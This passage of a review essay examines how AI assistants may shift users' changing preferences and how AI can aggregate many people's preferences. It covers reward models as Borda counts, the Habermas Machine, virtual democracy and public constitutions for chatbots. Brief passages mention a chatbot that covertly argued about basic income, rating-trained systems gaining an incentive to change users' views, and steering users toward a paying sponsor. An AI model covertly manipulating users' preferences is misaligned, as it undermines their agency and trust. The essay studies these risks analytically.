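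The formulas don't quite do this. Suppose Alice would rate burgers at 4 out of 10 without any influence. If the assistant raises her rating to 5 and it stays there, the gaps add up to 52 over a year of weekly steps. If the assistant raises it to 9 for only one week, they add up to 5. The budget treats the small lasting change as about ten times worse than the large brief one. That may be right, but it doesn't measure how much the assistant changed her. The maximum restricts how far Alice is from the baseline at any moment, not how fast she got there. With δ at 1, it allows an overnight jump of 0.9 but forbids a drift of 1.1 over ten years. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

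Comparing averages also leaves a loophole. If the assistant is equally likely to move Alice's rating to 7 or to 1, the average is still 4 and the gap is zero, even though her rating is certain to change a great deal. Comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would close the loophole.

The proposal also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, because comparing it with no teaching would count every successful lesson as excessive influence. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention protects people against manipulation but does little for those whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, and that respecting these people's agency may mean intervening. Choosing a baseline therefore involves deciding which changes are improvements, a question the proposal was meant to make less central.

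The limit on factual errors is most useful in Alice's case. The assistant broke the rule if it reassured her with false claims about burgers, but not if it truthfully told her that her last blood test was fine, even though the effect on her was the same. The rule also protects Bob while still allowing Diana's trainer to nudge her. It can't resolve disagreements that don't rest on a factual mistake, such as how much pleasure now is worth a year of life later. Kanwal and Tran also warn against applying it confidently where evidence is limited.

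### What a good assistant would do

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective gives acceptable results in every situation, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build on that kind of practical knowledge, arguing that an AI with wide responsibilities can't target preferences that change over time and vary with context, and should instead follow norms suited to its role. In their view, a general-purpose assistant should try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate and agree on what that involves.

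Roles do seem to explain why different helpers should treat Alice differently. It would be absurd for a waiter to refuse to bring her a burger because of something she said in March. But a dietitian she hired to keep her to a plan would be failing at his job if he handed her one without a word. By giving her instruction, Alice asked her assistant to be a little more like the dietitian. Clients can dismiss dietitians, though, and hardly anyone thinks a dietitian should hold a client to a diet for life against her settled wishes.

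An assistant could follow the same norm by letting Alice cancel the instruction at any time, with the cancellation taking effect the next day. She will probably leave the instruction in place if tonight's burger is a passing temptation, and if she has really changed her mind, she has to wait a day for a burger. The assistant can explain this when she first gives the instruction and ask whether a day is long enough. It doesn't have to decide which of her preferences is the true one, but setting the length of the delay still requires a judgement about how far her earlier preference should bind her later.

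This works less well for influence that Alice never sees. Norms for human assistants developed among people who served a few clients each and couldn't learn from millions of others how to change somebody's taste, so they don't settle how an assistant should choose which restaurants she hears about for ten years. Carroll and colleagues mention research on fiduciary AI as a possible source of ideas. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a duty to act in the client's interest, so an assistant with this duty could not steer Alice towards burgers because a burger chain had paid its maker. That would deal with conflicts of interest, but an honest assistant would still have to decide which of her interests to serve.

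Role-based norms also don't settle what to do when people disagree about what a good assistant does. One person may want an assistant that argues with them, while another wants one that obeys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as a reason to have many AI systems with different standards. But the preferences of the people who negotiate those standards also change, and their own assistants may already have influenced their idea of a good assistant.

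## Combining the preferences of many people with the help of AI

When many people share one outcome, somebody has to aggregate their preferences, which means combining them into one ranking, rule or decision. An assistant that orders dinner for Alice can ignore what Ben wants, but whoever books the caterer for their office can't, because everyone gets the same lunch. Similarly, a city has one budget, and a chatbot has one default way of answering a question about abortion.

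Designers need different things from aggregation. Someone choosing a default setting needs a single winner. A council needs a ranking so it can fund projects in order until the money runs out. A company writing rules for a chatbot needs rules that don't contradict each other. A politician preparing a law may only want an accurate picture of what people think, including where they disagree. AI can predict how people would vote on options they haven't seen and draft new options that more of them would accept, but someone still has to choose how to count the votes.

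### Arrow's theorem

Suppose Alice ranks noodles first, then curry, then salad. Ben ranks curry first, then salad, then noodles. Chloe ranks salad first, then noodles, then curry. Two of the three prefer noodles to curry, two prefer curry to salad, and two prefer salad to noodles. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

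- It gives a complete and transitive ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides.

Arrow's theorem means that a designer has to give up one of its conditions, and some are easier to give up than others. The first condition is often easy to relax. If the office is only deciding how much to spend per head, and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, majority votes can't form a cycle. The theorem also applies only to rankings. A rule that adds up how strongly people feel can avoid it, but such a rule needs a common scale for different people's feelings. The same difficulty arises in weighing one person's selves over time.

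### The voting rule inside a reward model

A company that trains a chatbot on human feedback pools the comparisons of many raters into one reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each person gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn at random.

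Suppose three people rank A first, then B, then C, and two people rank B first, then C, then A. A majority prefers A to B. But under the Borda count, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins.

| Way of counting | Original rankings | After one supporter of A switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote between A and B | A wins, 3–2 | B wins, 3–2 |
| Borda count | B wins, 7 points to 6 | B wins, 8 points to 5 |

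Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the original rankings gives B a score about 0.3 above A's. The model then predicts that people choose B over A 58% of the time, but only 40% do. B gains because everyone prefers it to C. Without C, A would have won, so this method violates Arrow's third condition. A team can change which of two good answers its chatbot learns to give by adding a bad answer to the comparisons, or by choosing which pairs to show most often.

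B may well be the better choice, since two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. The trouble is that a company can adopt this rule without anyone deciding that it should.

The last column of the table shows another problem, which no rule solves. One person moved B above A after seeing how the others voted, which was enough to reverse the majority, so the result depends on when the votes are counted.

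People can also misreport their rankings to get the result they want. If two of A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, the Borda scores become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, and A wins. This would look like preference drift to a company that had asked the same people before.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information annoys 80 students by 1 point each and benefits 20 others by 20 points each. Including it adds 320 points in total, but 80 of the 100 students prefer the answer without it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover such totals from comparisons alone. They add that giving less weight to intense preferences is sometimes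 wise, because a few people with extreme views could otherwise dominate.

Their remedy is to have the reward model produce a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, without telling the model which ratings were which. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness ratings, 77% when it learned only from harmlessness ratings, and 53% when it learned from both.

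The team then ranked answers by the bottom of their range. On trick requests, this cut how often the model preferred a harmful answer from 25% to 13%, but it lowered the model's accuracy in judging helpfulness by two percentage points. This ranking is also a voting rule that gives the most weight to whoever likes an answer least.

### Models that vote on people's behalf

In virtual democracy, a computer learns a model of each voter's preferences and, whenever a decision comes up, combines the votes that the models predict. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* for decisions that come too fast or too often for a real vote. They tried it on the choices of 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

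*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that designers often average the voters' models into one instead of holding a vote on each decision. The two methods can give different results. If two colleagues each prefer the cheap caterer to the good one by 1 point and a third prefers the good one by 4, the cheap caterer wins a vote but the good one scores higher in the averaged model. Over a year of monthly votes, the third colleague would lose every time, unless the office used a proportional rule that let her win about one month in three.

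Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, carried out the whole process for a medical decision. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

The team first asked 100 people what should and shouldn't affect a patient's priority. They mentioned age 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that shouldn't, though the instructions had given it as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. They chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker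 with cancer in remission in 6%. The Bradley-Terry scores that the team fitted to these choices put the patients in the same order as the percentages, as the Borda result predicts.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because nobody had asked people whether they would save one favoured patient over two others. In simulations, the original algorithm matched about 62% of each kind of patient. With the scores, it matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

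The top patient's score was about four times the runner-up's, but this reflects how many people agreed, not how much more they valued that patient's life. When the team replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, the results hardly changed, so the order matters most. The order depends on comparisons between similar patients, and people in the later kidney studies contradicted themselves most often on those comparisons. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange without consulting patients, donors and doctors.

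Newer systems use language models as voters. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a chapter based on work by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, describes volunteers who chose between random pairs of policy proposals. The trained models predicted the volunteers' preferences better than party lines alone. Adding the models' predictions to a sample of real answers estimated the whole population's preferences better than the sample alone. Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total only if they point in different directions, so adding more models won't help if they push everyone towards the same stereotype, as some digital twins did.

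*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes models that vote on behalf of absent voters, based on how those people voted before. It treats variation in a voter's preferences as random noise, which is reasonable when someone misses one meeting. But if someone has been away for five years, the model would keep casting votes that the person might no longer agree with.

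All these systems try to measure preferences without changing them. They could affect the views only of people who later live with the decisions.

### The Habermas Machine

People in the second kidney survey took seven minutes on average, which left them little time to reconsider. When the United States revised its rules for allocating kidneys, patients, doctors and advocates debated the details over many rounds. Many people praised the result, but the process took 20 years, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

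*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, an attempt to make such deliberation faster. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people debating under ideal conditions would come to agree. About five participants each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system then selects the best drafts by combining the predicted rankings, using a voting rule chosen so that near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Participants rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner in private, and the system writes revised versions for a final vote.

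In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than professional mediators. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the team adjusted for length.

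The machine also changed people's views. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, measured as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. In a group of five, one person switching sides to turn a 3–2 split into 4–1 adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. Agreement didn't change when participants only read and rated each other's opinions.

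Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, but the machine also took the minority's opinions into account. On average, 29% of a group were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques.

The system's training calls for caution because the team used ratings that people gave after reading the statements, so a statement could score well by fitting their views or by changing them. As with chatbots trained on users' ratings, this could create an influence incentive. The team checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning to one side moved towards that side, and found no sign of it. This check would detect slanted statements, but not statements that make agreement itself more appealing. Groups with a human mediator converged in a similar way when the human's statement won, which suggests that the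 convergence comes from mediation in general rather than something specific to the AI.

Participants reported their views immediately after the session, so nobody knows how much of the change lasted. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the effect on attitudes was gone within months.

### When a change of mind is the aim

The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Before deliberating, 39% agreed that Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter, and afterwards 51% did. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

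If a government wants to know what the country thinks about asylum, 39% is the better estimate, because the rest of the country hasn't deliberated. If it wants to know what people would think after hearing each other, 51% is more relevant, because the change is the purpose of the exercise. That figure still depends on what participants heard. This assembly had no expert testimony, so they may have exchanged mistakes as well as reasons.

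Ammann considers a value change legitimate if people direct it themselves. Participants in the Habermas Machine studies knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they could criticise them and see the response. This gave them more control than users of the chatbot that covertly argued about basic income. They had less control over the system's goal, since the designers built it to look for agreement.

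*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. On this view, a system that rewards agreement may end a useful argument too early. In their 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues had already considered whether agreement is a desirable aim. They suggest that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without sharing all the views in it.

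In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking the approval of thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten and finding a statement for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and finally for all ten groups together. People could check the statements at every level.

Such a pyramid can favour a minority, though. If six out of ten were enough to win at each level, a view could prevail with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 supporters out of 1,000, provided they sat at the right tables. Assigning seats at random makes this very unlikely, and a search for common ground is not a simple majority vote, but organisers should still compare the final statement with a direct vote of all 1,000.

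*Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit, because participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time but loses part of the benefit of deliberating, because participants don't learn from arguments that their representatives had. If a representative changes its position, somebody also has to find out whether the participant would have done the same.

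Curto (2026), in *KITA AI*, has language models play the people affected by a policy. The system reports who might be affected and why they would disagree, and it treats a failure to agree as a result worth explaining. This could help officials notice a group they had forgotten. But it has no real participants, so it doesn't measure or change anyone's preferences.

### Social influence and the accuracy of crowds

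Psychologists have studied a related question using factual estimates, which can be checked. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times, and some saw other people's estimates between rounds. Among those who did, answers became more alike and confidence grew, but the average did not become clearly more accurate.

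Simon Farrell replied in the same year that individuals' own answers had improved. Both claims can be true. Suppose three people estimate that a lunch has 200, 300 and 700 calories, and the true number is 500. After seeing the average of 400, each moves three quarters of the way towards it, to 350, 375 and 475. The average error per person falls from 233 to 100, but the group's average is still 400. All three estimates are now below 500, whereas one was above it before, so a dietitian who saw only the later answers would have good reason to rule out the correct one.

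Later experiments found that influence can also improve the average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported this for networks in which everybody had equal influence. People with more accurate estimates tended to revise them less, so they pulled the others towards the truth. In networks with one central person, the result depended on whether that person was right. In a study by Navajas and colleagues (2018), members of a crowd of 5,180 answered questions alone and then discussed some of the questions in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

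Talking therefore seems to help more than looking at a number, perhaps because people exchange reasons. This is encouraging for deliberation about beliefs, such as what a policy would cost. We can infer little from it about preferences, because there is no correct amount to like curry. If a group's preferences become more alike, no fact shows whether the earlier or the later ones were right. The problem Lorenz and colleagues found does apply to preferences in one respect, because ten people who have influenced each other provide less evidence about what a population wants than ten who haven't, as with the buyers in an information cascade.

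### Several statements instead of one

A designer can summarize a population's opinions with several statements instead of one that everyone agrees on. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for producing a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. A language model drafts a statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible, the system assigns it to the 20 who like it most, and the process repeats with the remaining people. If the model's drafts and predictions are perfect, a fifth of the people with a shared view provably can't be left out. This means that if any 20 people would all rate some statement at or above a certain level, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at or above that level.

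The team used the method to summarise the views of 100 Americans on abortion policy, then showed the results to a new sample of 100. In the new sample, 84 people said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one did not feel well represented. Since participants didn't discuss anything, the method measures opinions much more than it changes them. Some people may still have formed an opinion while reading a fluent statement of it.

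Language models make mistakes, so Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, proved a weaker guarantee that declines gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limited the total length of the list of statements and divided that length in proportion to support. If nine people hold a view and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly split, so the nine get 90% of the words. In tests on drug reviews and a public consultation, their system represented people better than four simpler methods.

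A representative list leaves the decision to somebody else. A parliament with five statements on abortion still has to pass one law.

### Public rules for a chatbot

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used public input to train a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The researchers used Polis, an online consultation platform, to ask 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275.

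Polis sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The team then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Multiplying the groups' levels of support protects the smaller group. If all of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.70 and misses the cut-off of about 0.72, although 89% of participants support it. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. The result also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but only 0.66 with four.

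Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The model trained on it showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles, and its lower bias doesn't show that it followed them.

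For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the company's written rules, the Model Spec. That model had already learned from human preferences, which may have raised the figure. OpenAI changed some of its rules in response and set other proposals aside, but it didn't ask participants whether the changes matched what they meant. One limitation it lists is that its method doesn't capture shifts in preferences over time.

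In a follow-up called *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the participants' reasons as about 15,000 criteria for good answers. One version keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones, and a shorter one keeps up to four compatible criteria per question. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked, and others wanted the Islamic context. The short version includes neither demand, so its readers wouldn't know about the dispute.

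The team tested both versions on new answers with 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scored answer a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. The short version did as well as the long one, so it loses little as a prediction of the average, but it leaves out who disagreed and why.

Governments mostly use AI for more modest tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) describes a review, carried out with the OECD, of 50 cases in 22 countries. The most common uses were making sense of large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating. Summarizing comments also aggregates preferences, because it involves choosing which comments to include.

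### Repeated curation

A chatbot's public rules may come from one survey, but companies collect feedback continually and train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse what happens when this cycle repeats indefinitely. In each round, the model's owner uses the Bradley-Terry formula to select outputs to train on. The public then selects from the new model's outputs by sharing or upvoting them, and the selected outputs join the data for the next round.

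Suppose the owner gives short and medium replies a score of 1 and long ones 0, while the public gives medium and long replies 1 and short ones 0. If each side chooses from many replies at a time, its selection multiplies each kind's share by exp(score), before rescaling. A full round, in which both sides choose, multiplies medium replies by e² and the other two kinds by e. If each kind starts with a third of the replies, medium replies make up 58% after one round and 99% after five. Short and long replies nearly disappear, although the owner liked short replies as much as medium ones and the public liked long replies as much as medium ones.

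Falahati and colleagues prove that only the shared favourites survive in such cases. Even perfect agreement between the owner and the public leads to a narrow result, because everything except their joint favourites dies out. They also prove that when the two sides have different favourites, no loop of this kind can have all three of these properties:

- It keeps some content that only the owner likes best and some that only the public likes best.
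- It gives both sides equal influence.
- It ends in the same place wherever it starts.

The paper concludes that when the owner and the public share no favourites, the owner decides what survives and the public can only choose among the owner's favourites. That conclusion seems to depend on how the two selections feed back into training. In the simple version above, the loop favours the replies with the highest total score. If the owner scores short, medium and long replies at 1, 0.8 and 0, and the public scores them at 0, 0.8 and 1, medium replies win, although they are neither side's favourite.

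The team's experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, doesn't show whether the result was the owner's choice or a compromise with the public. The owner and the public wanted sentences of different lengths, and the average ended up at about four words. However, the paper gives the owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another.

The analysis assumes that the original human-made data shrink to a negligible share. A company can prevent that by continuing to add text and judgements that didn't pass through its own model. The analysis also assumes fixed preferences. If people come to like the replies they see most, the loop would narrow their tastes along with the model's outputs, and their feedback would make the narrowing look like a success.

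### What designers can do

The order of steps matters most when combining people's preferences. If an office manager wants to know which caterer people prefer, everyone should rank the options privately before discussing them or seeing how others voted, because nobody can recover these independent rankings later. The manager should also choose the voting rule before seeing the rankings, because someone who has seen them can pick the rule that gives the result they want.

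People can then talk, with or without an AI mediator, and rank the options again in private, which makes it less likely that they are only being polite to the group. Some answers change even without discussion, so the manager needs a comparison group to measure the discussion's effect. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the staff rank the caterers twice without discussing them, and 15% change their first choice. If 35% of those who discussed the caterers change theirs, the discussion accounts for about 20 percentage points. The winner stays the same if equal numbers moved in each direction, but the discussion may have decided the result if most moved from A to B.

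Asking a third time some weeks later shows whether the change lasted. This isn't worth the trouble for a one-month contract, but for the rules of a chatbot that millions of people use, it costs little compared with training the model. A company could repeat the vote on a fixed schedule with a fresh sample each time. Each sample should include some people who rarely use the chatbot, since regular users' preferences may already reflect its influence.

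The published result should include the disagreement. For the five people choosing between A, B and C, an honest report would show that A beats B three to two, B wins the Borda count, and two people rank A last. It would also give the figures from before and after any discussion. Readers can then see that the choice between A and B depended partly on the voting rule.

Sometimes the rankings before and after discussion favour different options, and the designer has to choose which ranking to use. The reasons people give for switching are the best guide. For example, if people switched from caterer A to caterer B because they learned that A had failed a hygiene inspection, the later ranking should count. If they switched after seeing that B was ahead, and can't name anything they learned about either caterer, the earlier ranking is better evidence of what they want to eat.
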